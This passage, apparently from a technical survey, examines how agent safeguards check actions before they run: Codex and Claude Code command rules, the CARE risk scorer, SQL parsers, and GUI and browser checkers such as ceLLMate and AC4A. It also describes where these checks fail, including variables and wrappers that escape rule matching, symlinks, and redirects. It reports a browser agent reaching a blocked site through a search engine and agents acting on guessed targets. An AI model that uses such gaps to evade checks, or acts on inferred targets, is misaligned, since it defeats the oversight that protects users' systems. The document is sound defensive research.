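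OpenAI calls this conservative, and it is for rules that allow commands. If a rule allows `git add` but the script also contains a variable, the rule no longer matches, so Codex does not allow the script on the basis of that rule. But a rule that forbids a program also stops matching when the script contains a variable. Protection then comes from the other two layers in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The sandbox limits where a command can write and whether it can reach the network, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user. A rule that allowed everything starting with `bash -lc` would be a serious mistake because, according to the documented matching behavior, it would cover every script that Codex does not split.

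OpenAI labels the rules experimental and warns that they may change, but it described the three decisions and the matching in the same words in March and May 2026.

### The command rules in Claude Code

Claude Code interprets more of the line than Codex does. According to Anthropic, it splits a command at the same four operators, and also at `|&`, `&` and line breaks, and runs the line without a prompt only if every part is allowed. Deny rules, which block a command, and ask rules, which require a prompt, also apply inside loops and substitutions. An ask rule for `git clean` therefore applies to `echo "$(git clean -f)"`, which Codex would treat as a single unit. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

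Before it compares a command with the rules, Claude Code strips a fixed list of wrappers, including `timeout`, `nice` and `nohup`. It doesn't strip tools that start commands in a development environment, such as `docker exec`, so a wildcard rule that allows one of these tools also allows any command the tool can start. If a command begins by setting a variable, deny and ask rules ignore the setting for any variable, while allow rules ignore it only for variables that Anthropic considers safe. A command that sets any other variable is therefore more likely to be blocked or to need the user's approval.

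Claude Code normally runs commands on a built-in read-only list, such as `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and `find`, without a prompt. Users can't edit the list, but they can add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before running any given command on it. Claude Code still prompts for some commands that may be less harmless than they look. For example, it prompts when `find` or `sort` comes with an unquoted wildcard, because the shell might replace the wildcard with a file name that the program reads as an option. It also prompts when a command sets the `PATH` variable, which determines where the shell looks for programs. It asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters.

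Claude Code treats the target of a redirection as a file that the agent would read or write directly. Permission to run `git commit` therefore doesn't include permission to redirect its output to a file. Codex would not split a line that contains a redirection.

Anthropic states that a deny or ask rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". The rule matches the way the model usually writes a command, but a command written differently can run the same program. File rules have a similar gap, because they don't apply to a Python script that opens the files itself. Anthropic refers users to the sandbox for limits that don't depend on the command's text.

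The design has changed during 2026. In May, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* listed fewer wrappers and lacked the warning about security boundaries. Anthropic has since added checks on files that a command reads through `<` and files that `tee` writes. It has also removed some needless prompts. In May, any line that combined `cd` with `git` triggered a prompt, but now such a line triggers one only if `cd` moves to a different folder.

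Codex's parser accepts only the simplest scripts, which leaves less room for error, but variables, wildcards and redirections are so common that it won't accept many useful lines. Claude Code's rules can handle those lines individually, but Anthropic has to find and maintain a long list of special cases, and every omission could let a harmful command through or cause a needless question.

### Variant (b) in both designs

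In Codex, variant (b) has to run through a shell because only a shell can replace `$LOG_DIR` with its value. The variable also prevents Codex from splitting the script, so rules that allow or forbid `find` don't apply. The approval policy determines whether Codex asks the user, and the deletion can succeed inside the sandbox only if the sandbox may write to the folder. OpenAI's documentation of the rules doesn't specify either outcome.

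Writing out the folder would help only a little, even if Codex then split the script. A rule matching `find /srv/app/test-logs` would cover both a harmless listing and a deletion, because it matches only the beginning of the command and `-delete` comes at the end.

Claude Code detects the deletion. `find` is on the read-only list, but a general rule that allows `find` doesn't cover commands with `-delete`, so Claude Code prompts in Manual mode, where the user approves actions. Allowing this exact command won't prevent the prompt next time, because the asterisk in `*.log` makes Claude Code treat the rule as a pattern. An exact rule would be of little use anyway, because the dates change every month. Instead, the user or organisation can supply a hook, a program that inspects the full command before it runs and can approve it. In auto mode, Anthropic's model-based reviewer checks the command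 instead of the user.

Neither set of rules determines which folder `$LOG_DIR` refers to. Claude Code's prompt shows the command, but the user may not know the variable's value either, and would then be approving a deletion without knowing its target. A `delete_files` request has a separate field for the target.

### How CARE scores a command

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that estimates how dangerous a shell command is. The work was partly motivated by a published vulnerability in Claude Code versions before 1.0.93, where some commands that weren't read-only could pass the read-only check. The system's input is the command and a few facts about the machine, such as the location of the agent's working folder. It doesn't include the user's request or the conversation.

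CARE first canonicalises the command, converting different ways of writing the same command into one standard form. It removes outer shells and wrappers, standardises quotation marks and escapes, decodes common encodings and undoes simple disguises. It does this in one pass with fixed rules, without running anything, and keeps the original text so later steps can examine both versions. Liu and colleagues do not claim to recover the full meaning of every command.

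CARE then calculates four scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | How CARE obtains it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The most serious feature in the syntax tree | Ordinary pipe 0.05; one substitution 0.30; output fed into an interpreter 1.00 |
| Meaning | The class of the program, with additions for risky options | `cat` 0.00; `cp` 0.15; unknown program 0.35; `curl` 0.40; `sudo` 0.75 |
| Path | The most sensitive file involved, with separate values for reading and writing | Working folder 0; reading in `/etc` 0.10; writing in `/etc` 0.70; secret keys 0.85 |
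| Pattern | The strongest match among 139 rules for known dangerous commands | A rule's confidence, multiplied by 1.00, 0.85 or 0.60 depending on its source |

The meaning score relies on a table of about 250 program names. Among the pattern rules, those from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, carry full weight, and those that Liu and colleagues wrote without a public source carry the least. CARE denies a command without scoring it if the parser fails and the command contains a high-risk word.

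The total is a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command with a total below 0.15 and denies one with a total of 0.35 or more. The largest weight on any of the four scores is 0.3, so a command that is alarming in only one respect can't reach 0.35. CARE therefore also denies a command with a total between the two thresholds, without further review, if there is strong evidence of one kind, such as a write to a protected path or any access to secret keys. It sends the other commands in this range to Qwen3-Coder-30B, a mid-sized open model, with a summary of the evidence and an instruction to refuse if in doubt.

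Liu and colleagues give the example of a developer who copies a finished build to another machine with `rsync`. The meaning score is 0.40 because the program uses the network, and the pattern score is 0.75 because a rule matches transfers between machines. The other scores are zero. The total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for denial, so the model allows the command.

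For variant (b), the result would depend heavily on the tables. `find` is in the read-only class and starts with a meaning score of 0.00, so CARE needs a more specific rule to detect the deletion. CARE also has no path to score unless it can determine the value of `LOG_DIR`.

### How well CARE works

The main test had 549 commands. The 220 dangerous ones came mostly from public collections of attack tests, and the 329 safe ones mostly from a collection of everyday shell commands. Liu and colleagues kept variants of the same command together when they split the data, so that they did not tune CARE's settings on variants of the test commands.

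| Checker | Dangerous commands detected | False blocks | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |
| CARE without the model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| Model judge alone | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian (IBM's safety classifier) | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| 22 fixed text patterns | 17.27% | 0.00% | 0.01 ms |

CARE missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands and blocked three of the 329 safe ones. Its model reviewed 23 commands and allowed three, all harmless `rsync` transfers. That is too few to show that the model helps, and Liu and colleagues report that the difference is not statistically significant.

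The model judge that CARE was compared with was the same Qwen model, given a short prompt and limited to a one-word answer, so the test doesn't show how well a leading 2026 model with time to reason would do. CARE would probably still be faster, since it settles most commands without a model.

CARE had little effect on how many everyday tasks the agent solved. Of 300 tasks, the agent solved 57.00% with CARE, 57.33% with no checker, and 50.00% with the model judge.

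Liu and colleagues also removed one layer at a time from the version without the model and measured F1, which combines the share of dangerous commands detected with the share of blocks that were correct. F1 was 84.99% with every layer. It fell by 26.68 percentage points without the meaning layer, 16.95 without the path layer, 9.50 without the pattern layer and 1.79 without the syntax-tree layer.

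So what a program does and which files it touches gave far more information about danger than the structure of the line did. Parsing is still necessary, because a checker has to separate the commands in a line before it can look up each program and path, and Liu and colleagues consider the tree important for pipes and nested commands. Some of the gap may also come from the scoring arithmetic. They tuned the thresholds with all four scores in place, and removing a score with a weight of 0.3 can lower the total much more than removing one with a weight of 0.1.

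With the threshold lowered from the default 0.15 to 0.10, the version without the model detected 96.82% of the dangerous commands but blocked 23.10% of the safe ones. An unknown program with no other warning sign scores 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, so the lower threshold blocks it and the default doesn't. This probably explains much of the increase in blocked commands. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore mainly deciding whether to let unfamiliar programs run.

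CARE had mixed results on data from other sources. Liu and colleagues tested it on misuses of ordinary programs from the GTFOBins catalogue, disguised commands, and published attack code from Exploit-DB, pairing each set with an equal number of safe commands.

| Data | CARE: F1 | CARE: false blocks | Model judge: F1 | Model judge: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTFOBins | 68.91% | 13.04% | 83.56% | 23.19% |
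| Disguised commands | 88.62% | 11.60% | 87.81% | 25.20% |
| Exploit-DB | 66.33% | 8.13% | 73.95% | 21.95% |

CARE's F1 was 85.64% on the main test, much lower on GTFOBins and Exploit-DB, and slightly higher on the disguised commands. Its false-block rate was 0.91% on the main test and higher on the other three, partly because Liu and colleagues chose some safe commands that look dangerous, such as one that clears temporary files. Agents do issue such commands, so the higher rates may be closer to what happens in everyday use. On Exploit-DB, the 22 fixed text patterns reached an F1 of 81.52%, higher than either checker in the table.

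In the last experiment, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-30B 600 harmful tasks, passed the resulting commands through each checker and ran the approved ones in a sandbox. They defined "realised harm" as the share of the 600 that passed the checker and ran successfully. It was 74.83% with no checker and 37.33% with CARE without the model, the lowest of any checker that used no model. Adding the model to CARE raised it to 52.50%, because the model approved commands that the fixed rules would have stopped. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model was more lenient because it had written the commands itself. A different reviewer might do better, but they did not test one.

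On this evidence, an operator more worried about attacks than interruptions should deny commands in the middle band and leave the model out. Even then, more than a third of the harmful commands ran. CARE also judges each command separately, so it can miss harm that builds up over several individually innocuous commands.

Another difficulty with CARE's labels is that CARE never sees the user's request. One of the dangerous commands in the test deletes everything in the system's log folder, and CARE denies a disguised version of it in one of Liu and colleagues' examples. This is the right decision when an agent is under attack, but CARE would also deny the command if an administrator had asked for exactly that deletion.

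## Reading database queries, scripts and screen actions

Agents also send database queries, scripts and screen actions. A reviewer can usually see the action and target in a database query. In a script, they may be determined only as it runs, and a reviewer can't tell either from a click alone.

### SQL queries

Suppose the test server also keeps its logs in a database table called `test_logs`. The agent could send this statement:

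```
DELETE FROM test_logs
WHERE created >= '2026-04-01' AND created < '2026-05-01'
```

SQL is easier to read than shell because a database doesn't rewrite the text of a statement before running it. SQLGlot, a parser written in Python that supports many SQL dialects, turns a query into a syntax tree and can list the tables and columns the query mentions. If a statement deletes April's rows from `test_logs`, a checker can use the tree to identify the deletion, the table, the date filter and the only column involved, `created`.

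Without its second line, the statement is still valid SQL:

`DELETE FROM test_logs`

The tree now has no filter, so the database would delete every row in the table. The action and target are the same, but the scope has grown from one month to the whole table. In both cases, finding the number of rows requires a lookup.

Searching a query for keywords is a poor substitute for parsing it. *Soteria* (2026), which presents a system for planning and enforcing safe agent behaviour, has a rule that deletions must include a `WHERE` clause, but the rule only tests whether a query containing the word `DELETE` also contains the word `WHERE`. That stops the shorter statement above, but would allow an unfiltered deletion with `WHERE` in a comment or another part of the query. The rule would also block a harmless statement that saves a note containing the word `DELETE`. A parser avoids both errors, although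 it can't guarantee that a filter is useful. For example, a deletion of all rows created after 1970 has a `WHERE` clause and would still empty the table.

One tool request can also contain several statements. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes a study in which agents were given everyday tasks such as "Mark prod order 42 as shipped". The study's SQL drivers accepted several statements in one call, so a checker needs an action record for each statement. The study also covered MongoDB, Redis and other systems whose request languages a SQL parser can't read. Some database clients have commands that open a shell, so the agents sent their statements from a process without one.

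If an agent only needs to answer questions, the check can be simple. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about crash records. The system accepts a single statement that begins with `SELECT` or `WITH`, rejects write operations, and checks the names in the query against the database's actual tables and columns. It repeats the read-only check just before running the query, and limits the running time and the number of rows returned. Checking the first word alone would not be enough, because in some databases, including PostgreSQL, a query that begins with `WITH` can delete rows.

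A more detailed check compares a query with the user's permissions. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) reduces each query to a set of (table, column, operation) triples. The query complies if the user's role permits every triple. A query can fail this check even when the user is entitled to the answer, because the model may write a query that reads an unnecessary table or column.

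Permission for a column can also depend on how the query uses it. For example, a company might let an analyst calculate the average salary but not list individual salaries. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) distinguishes between displaying a column, joining tables on it, filtering by it and aggregating it. The method uses constrained decoding to remove the names of columns that the user may not use in that part of the query, and refuses the query if no permitted column is left. As with the closed list of folders in `delete_files`, the model may have to pick a permitted column that is wrong for the question.

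### What the query text leaves out

`test_logs` could be a *view* rather than a table. A view is a saved query that behaves like a table, and deleting from it can remove rows from an underlying table that other teams use under another name. The database might also have a *trigger*, code that runs automatically when rows change. A trigger could copy the deleted rows to an archive or delete related rows elsewhere. Neither the view's definition nor the trigger appears in the statement.

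A call to a *stored procedure*, a program kept in the database, shows even less of what will run. A parser can extract a name and a date from `CALL clean_logs('2026-04')`, but not the deletion, which is in the procedure's code. Even a `SELECT` can change data if it calls a function that writes.

A checker with access to the database's catalogue can look up these definitions. A view's definition usually shows which tables are involved. Procedures are harder to check because they can contain loops and conditions and can assemble new SQL as they run. A read-only database account helps, but some procedures run with their creator's rights, which would make them confused deputies like Hardy's compiler.

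### Why no checker can predict every script

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no program can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This result, known as Rice's theorem, applies to behaviour, such as whether a script deletes a file, and not to text, such as whether the script contains the word `unlink`.

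No program can always tell whether a script deletes anything. If a script runs a calculation that deletes nothing and then deletes a file, it deletes the file only if the calculation eventually finishes. A program that could always detect deletion could therefore also tell whether any calculation finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve for all cases.

The theorem still allows a checker to be right about most scripts, or to answer "unknown" when it can't tell. A checker can also err consistently in one direction. If it treats every doubtful script as one that deletes files, it will never miss a deletion, but it will block some harmless scripts.

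Variant (c) of the log example shows how quickly doubt arises. Its settings file might contain this line:

`LOG_DIR = "/srv/app/" + os.environ["LOG_KIND"]`

The folder then depends on `LOG_KIND`, a variable set on the machine that runs the script. The same script could delete test logs on one server and payment logs on another.

### Three partial answers for scripts

*Static analysis* examines a script without running it. Here it could follow `LOG_DIR` into the settings file and find that the path begins with `/srv/app/`, but not which folder comes next. It becomes much more reliable if the agent has to write in a restricted, less flexible language, such as one that allows only fixed values, a short list of functions and loops over lists of known length. The checker rejects everything else, so it no longer has to guess, much as Codex does not split shell scripts that contain more than plain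 words. Variant (c) would be rejected because it imports another file, and the agent would have to write out the folder.

Another approach is to check the script as it runs. An *interpreter*, the program that executes a script step by step, can pause before each call that matters. By the time it reaches `f.unlink()`, which deletes a file, `f` has a definite value, such as `/srv/app/test-logs/2026-04-03.log`, so the checker only has to judge the next step instead of predicting the whole script. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called CaMeL that works this way. It separates planning from data processing, and its interpreter records which values depend on which others and checks the rules at every tool call. In variant (c), such an interpreter could record that the folder came from a machine setting and not from the user.

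The drawback is that the checker checks the script's actions one at a time. If the 150th file turns out to be an invoice, the script has already deleted 149 others. A safer script would collect the list of files and pass it to a single deletion call. The interpreter also can't track what happens inside another program that the script starts.

Monitoring at the operating system level doesn't have this gap, because a script in any language must call the kernel to remove a file, and a monitor such as AgentBouncer can refuse the call. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that checks on a tool's parameters don't control what a child process does after the tool starts. They also note that kernel calls reveal little about meaning. If an attacker's text has misled the agent into writing false information to a file, the call looks like an ordinary write. They propose checking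 the meaning of each action first, then enforcing the result at the kernel.

Even monitoring the kernel of the agent's machine may miss what a database query does. If the agent sends `DELETE FROM test_logs` to a database on another server, the local kernel handles only a network message, and the rows are deleted on the other server.

### Why a click is hard to read

Variant (d) consists only of screen positions and key presses. Rules about such actions don't work, as *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) explains. A rule that allows clicks at one position but not at another makes no sense, because what is at a position depends on the website, the state of the page and the screen's resolution.

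Rules about slightly higher-level actions can also fail. When Meng and colleagues blocked a browser agent from opening a site directly, it reached the site through a search engine. They therefore check something other than the agent's on-screen actions, and two other research systems do the same in different ways.

### Checking the expected state of an app

*Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriSafe Agent, a checker for agents that operate phone apps. It predicts the state an action would leave the app in and compares that state with the user's instruction, translated into formal logic.

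The app's developer first declares which facts matter, such as the name of the selected restaurant and the time of the booking. The developer also wraps the code behind important buttons, so that pressing one sends the new values to the checker before that code runs. Lee and colleagues estimate that this takes 5 to 10 lines of code for each state.

A language model then translates the user's instruction into rules. For a request to book restaurant R before 7 PM today, the main rule is:

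`RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(date = Today, time < 19:00, available = True) → Reserve`

Every condition to the left of the arrow must hold before the agent may make the reservation. To catch mistakes, another model translates the rules back into ordinary language, and a third compares the result with the instruction.

From then on, ordinary code evaluates the rules. If an action makes a condition false, VeriSafe Agent warns the agent but lets it repeat the action, since later steps may make the condition true. For example, an agent that has to buy three apples may add them one at a time. The app carries out a critical action, such as the final press of the Reserve button, only if all the conditions hold.

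In variant (d), the file manager's developer would have to declare the selected folder and dates. The rule could then be:

`Selection(folder = "/srv/app/test-logs", from = 2026-04-01, to = 2026-04-30) → Delete`

When the agent pressed Delete, the checker would read which items were selected rather than rely on the coordinates of the clicks. If the agent had selected invoices, the deletion wouldn't run.

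Lee and colleagues tested the system on 300 instructions in 18 apps, using GPT-4o. The recorded actions matched the instruction in half of the cases. In the rest, the researchers had changed a detail, such as "top-selling books" to "newly released books", so that the actions no longer matched. Accuracy was 94.3% when the system translated each instruction from scratch. It rose to 98.33% when the system already had a stored list of relevant conditions for each instruction, with a false-positive rate of 2.7% (four false blocks) and a false-negative rate of 0.7% (one miss).

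The checker's feedback also helped the agent complete more tasks. On 25 difficult tasks, the agent completed 10 alone, 19 with the basic version of VeriSafe Agent and 23 with the version that had stored conditions. When GPT-4o reviewed the agent's actions instead, the agent still failed all 15 tasks it had failed alone.

These results depend on an accurate description of each app. Lee and colleagues didn't have the apps' source code, so they annotated the screens by hand. The errors in their test were also mismatched instructions, not attacks. An attack would be harder to stop because the agent marks which actions are critical, and a hijacked agent might not mark them.

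Another weakness is that VeriSafe Agent treats two pieces of text as equal if a model rates their meanings as similar enough. This helps match "Jan 01" with "January 1st", but two folders with similar names can hold very different files.

### Reading the browser's requests

Meng and colleagues built ceLLMate, a browser extension that reads the HTTP requests the browser sends to a website's server and ignores clicks. These requests have more stable meanings than clicks. On the code-hosting site GitLab, for example, a particular request adds a login key to the user's account, whichever buttons the agent pressed to send it.

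To interpret the requests, ceLLMate needs an *agent sitemap*, a list that matches each type of request to a named action such as `PlaceOrder`. Meng and colleagues expect each website's developers to write one. Developers or other trusted parties also write policies, such as one that allows purchases up to a chosen amount. A language model selects the policies that the user's task requires and fills in the amount, and the user confirms the selection. The extension then allows or blocks each request according to those policies.

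The request doesn't always contain all the information needed to apply the policy. For example, Amazon's order total appears on the page but not in the request that places the order. ceLLMate therefore reads the total from the page and keeps it up to date. If the agent changes a quantity and orders immediately, ceLLMate's total may be out of date, so it slows down rapid changes. It can also count requests, because a limit of $50 per order would otherwise allow two orders of $49.

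For the main security test, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that acted like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab. The scripts attempted attacks such as deleting projects, stealing access tokens and giving an attacker access. ceLLMate blocked all 12 because its policy for the user's task allowed only reading and writing GitLab issues, and every attack required some other action. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ceLLMate would not have blocked an attack that used a permitted action, such as posting private information in a comment.

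The quality of the policy therefore depends on the model's selection. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 chose exactly the right policies for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of website. On 32 shopping tasks that also required details such as a spending limit, they got everything right in 26 to 31. One mistake was confusing a wishlist with a shopping cart.

The extension slowed browsing only moderately. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with 300. A bigger practical problem is that someone has to write the sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote their GitLab sitemap of 51 operations by hand, and a website gets no protection for actions missing from its sitemap. ceLLMate also can't interpret WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates.

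ceLLMate could check variant (d) only if the file manager runs in the browser, where pressing Delete sends an HTTP request that should identify the files. An ordinary desktop file manager sends no HTTP request, so ceLLMate would have nothing to check.

### Mapping operations to permissions

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resources an agent acts on, so the same permission applies whether the agent uses a typed call or a web page. Each permission combines an action and a resource, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Resources form a hierarchy, so permission for a year includes all its months.

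For typed calls, each application supplies a *permission function*, which takes the operation and its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing remains. Suppose a call reads the calendar from 1 January to 15 February. If the permission function works in whole months and the user has granted only January, February remains and AC4A blocks the call. Rounding up to whole months is safe, but the user has to grant access to all of February even though the call needs only 15 days of it.

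In the log example, `delete_files` would need permission to write to `/srv/app/test-logs`. Granting that permission would not authorise the same call on the build logs.

For web pages, a configuration file links parts of the page to resources and actions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A covers every part the agent lacks permission for. An agent with permission to read June's calendar can see the events but not the Save button. In a browser version of variant (d), AC4A could cover the Delete button in the same way, but the agent in (d) pressed a key, which would probably need separate treatment. Parts of the page that the file doesn't mention stay visible and usable.

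Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A but did not measure how often it makes mistakes. In one demonstration, an agent booked a flight using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A blocked the agent from reading July's calendar when it had permission only for June, from adding an event when it had permission only to read, and from seeing the credit card until the user allowed it. The researchers triggered the unauthorised requests on purpose.

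They consider keeping the mappings up to date the most important practical limitation. They wrote the Outlook file without Microsoft's help, but a page redesign could make it wrong, and a wrong mapping can block legitimate work or allow unauthorised access. Their sample permission function for a calendar has a weakness of this kind, because it infers the action from words in the operation's name and treats any name it doesn't recognise as a read.

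AC4A's permissions are also broad in some respects. Permission to change an event on a certain day lets the agent delete a different event on that day. Unlike ceLLMate, AC4A can't easily express a spending limit.

### Where to read the action

The same deletion looks different depending on where the checker reads it.

| Where the checker reads | What it sees in the log example | What it may get wrong or miss |
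|---|---|---|
| App state | Files from April selected in the test-log folder | The developer's description of the app may be wrong |
| Typed call | `delete_files` with a folder and two dates | The tool may do something else |
| HTTP request | A request to delete certain files | The sitemap may be wrong, and local actions don't appear |
| Operating system | 212 separate requests to remove a file | Nothing shows that the user asked for April's test logs |

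A checker working close to the operating system sees what really happens but can't tell what it is for, while one working closer to the user's instruction knows the purpose but relies on someone's description of what the software will do.

Restrictions can also disappear between these levels. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The system turns this into a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would accept a message to Bob, because the restrictions on recipient and content are no longer there. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a formula:

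α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that enforce it. E stands for the effects those controls allow, and α translates those effects into the policy's terms. The formula requires every translated effect to be in ⟦P⟧, the set of effects the policy permits. A message to Bob breaks this requirement even though the credential is genuine.

Permission functions, agent sitemaps and declared app states all serve as α, and all three depend on people writing them correctly. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an *effect contract* that describes the resources the tool may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make. Developers would have to update the contract whenever the tool changed, since a tool may start forwarding data to an outside service without changing its name or arguments.

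Important actions are worth checking at two levels. In the log example, a checker could approve the deletion of April's test logs, list the 212 files and pass the list to a monitor at the operating-system level, which would block the deletion of any other file. This would work without the monitor having to interpret "last month" or the checker having to predict what the script does. For database rows, the second check would have to run in the database itself.

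## Finding the real target and how far the action reaches

A tool request contains names, but any damage falls on the objects behind them. Suppose the agent responds to the log request with this command on 12 May:

`find /srv/app/test-logs/ -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete`

A checker that parses the line correctly identifies a deletion, a folder and an age limit. When it lists the matching files, it finds 12,000, but the developer's team has only 340 test logs from April, including those in subfolders.

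The agent got the target wrong, because the folder is a link to storage that several teams share. It also got the scope wrong, because `-mtime +30` selects files older than 30 days rather than last month's files. A checker needs different information to detect each mistake.

### File paths

To find out which files a path refers to, a checker has to take four steps:

1. Complete a relative path. `test-logs` means `/srv/app/test-logs` only if the command runs in `/srv/app`, so the checker needs the working folder at that point in the line, after any `cd`.
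2. Follow the links. A *symbolic link* is a small file that contains another path, and the operating system normally continues from that path when it reaches the link.
3. Match any wildcards against the files that exist in the resolved folder.
4. Apply the rules to the resulting paths instead of the original text. CARE's path score, for example, is only meaningful if the path is the real one.

For step 2, the checker should have the operating system resolve the path, because editing the text can give the wrong target. For example, `..` means the parent folder, so a text edit would shorten `/srv/app/test-logs/..` to `/srv/app`. If `test-logs` is a link to `/mnt/shared/logs`, though, a program that opens the original path gets `/mnt/shared`.

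Programs also differ in whether they follow links. According to GNU's manual, `find` doesn't follow symbolic links unless the user adds an option such as `-H` or `-L`. In the command above, the slash after `test-logs` has a similar effect, because it makes the operating system go through the link to the folder behind it. *FIND(1P)*, in the POSIX Programmer's Manual, requires `find` to use the starting path exactly as typed, including any trailing slash. Without the slash, `find` would examine only the link, whose name doesn't end in `.log`, and delete nothing. With `-L`, it would also follow any links inside the shared storage, possibly into other folders.

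The developer of a typed tool can have Linux refuse such paths. *openat2(2)*, in the Linux man-pages, explains that a program that opens a folder with the system call `openat2` can forbid symbolic links anywhere in the path. Debian's *openat2.2* describes another option, which rejects any path that leads outside a chosen directory. If `delete_files` used either option, with `/srv/app` as the chosen directory, it would stop at the link, but it would also stop at a harmless one, such as a link the team created when it moved its own logs to a larger disk.

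### Web addresses and cloud resources

A request to one web address can also end up at another. A server can answer with a *redirect*, a reply that contains a new address, and client software often contacts that address automatically. With some redirects, the client sends the same data to the new address, so an agent that uploads a report to an approved host could also send it to a host nobody approved. To prevent this, the checker can turn off automatic redirects and treat each redirect as a new request.

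The checker also has to parse the address, because searching it for a familiar name is unreliable. For example, `github.com.example.net` belongs to the owner of `example.net`, not to GitHub.

In a cloud service, the name in a command is often only part of the resource's identity. AWS identifies a database table by its region, account number and name, but a command to delete the table `test-logs` may contain only the name. The command-line program takes the account from the active credentials and usually the region from its settings. The same command could therefore delete a test table in one terminal and a live one in another.

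A checker can query the cloud service to find out which account the credentials belong to. It then needs a list, kept by the organisation, of which accounts are for testing and which are for live services. The word "test" in a resource's name is weak evidence, because a live service may have started using the resource since it was named.

### People and accounts that share a name

In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) measured how often agents choose the right tool but the wrong target. They wrote 60 office tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tickets. In one type of task, the user asks the agent to email "Alex" when several people have that name. They ran each task with five models and six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs, and no run used the wrong tool.

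Four of the methods required the agent to act without asking, and it acted on the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs. The other two added a gate that let a tool call through only if the evidence clearly favoured one candidate. With the gate, the agent never acted on the wrong target, but it completed far fewer tasks.

| Method | Wrong target | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 26.0% | 74.0% |
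| Gate on confidence | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Gate that also requires recorded evidence | 0.0% | 26.0% |

Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that neither gate asked an unnecessary question, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if the task had a single plausible target from the start. In at least 42% of runs, the confidence gate stopped the agent from completing a task that it completed correctly when acting directly. A real agent can ask questions even without a gate, so 26% probably overestimates how often it would choose wrongly.

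The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of task. When the right calendar event depended on its date, agents that had to act chose the wrong one in at least 90% of runs. When people or objects had similar names, they chose wrongly in 20%. They made no errors with document versions or similar customer accounts.

The gate's rule has two parts. Each candidate gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the user's words, and the gate accepts the best candidate e₁ over the runner-up e₂ only if

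s(e₁) > τ and s(e₁) − s(e₂) > δ

The first condition excludes weak matches and the second excludes near ties. In the experiment, the models compared the candidates in response to a structured prompt, and nobody calibrated the scores. The formula therefore describes a design, and the results don't show which values of τ and δ would work.

Sometimes even good evidence leaves two candidates. *Time and Space* (2026), which describes a memory system for personal assistants, gives the example of a family's records in which "mom" can mean the user's mother or mother-in-law. A bank transfer marked "mom living expenses" suggests that the recipient is one of the two, but not which one. The system keeps both candidates until a second source settles the question, such as a document that states the relationship or a confirmation from the user. Choosing too early is risky because a wrong link looks the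 same as a correct one once stored.

An agent can also learn to guess. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent failed an email task because it had entered people's names where the tool required addresses. It then wrote itself a guideline to pick the best match when several contacts match a name, such as the person in the same city or the most recent contact, and to ask the user only if the choice is still unclear. An agent following this guideline would avoid the formatting error but could send a message to the wrong person at a valid address.

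*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for agents that query company databases. Before any query runs, a separate component converts the name to a unique identifier. It considers only records the user is allowed to access, accepts a single match, asks for clarification if there are several, and stops if there are none. However, if two customers have the same name and the user has access to only one of them, the component can accept that one automatically even though the user meant the other.

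### Three sources of a target

A target can come from the user, from a trusted lookup or from the model's own inference. Targets that come from the user are the easiest to check. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to delete the duplicate record `rec-123`. The paper's gateway lets the agent delete only that record, so a call that names `rec-124` fails.

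In a lookup, the user describes the target and a reliable source identifies it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between using a source as evidence and giving it authority. If a user has allowed a message to a partner company's contact, the agent can use a trusted directory to identify the contact as Alice. But an instruction in a document to copy in Bob doesn't make him a permitted recipient.

In Anthropic's "cancel my job" case, the agent inferred its target. It queried the cluster, got a list of real jobs, and chose one because its name was the closest match. A checker should treat a target as looked up only if the lookup finds exactly one object that fits the user's words. If it finds several and the model picks one, the target is inferred, even though the identifier is genuine.

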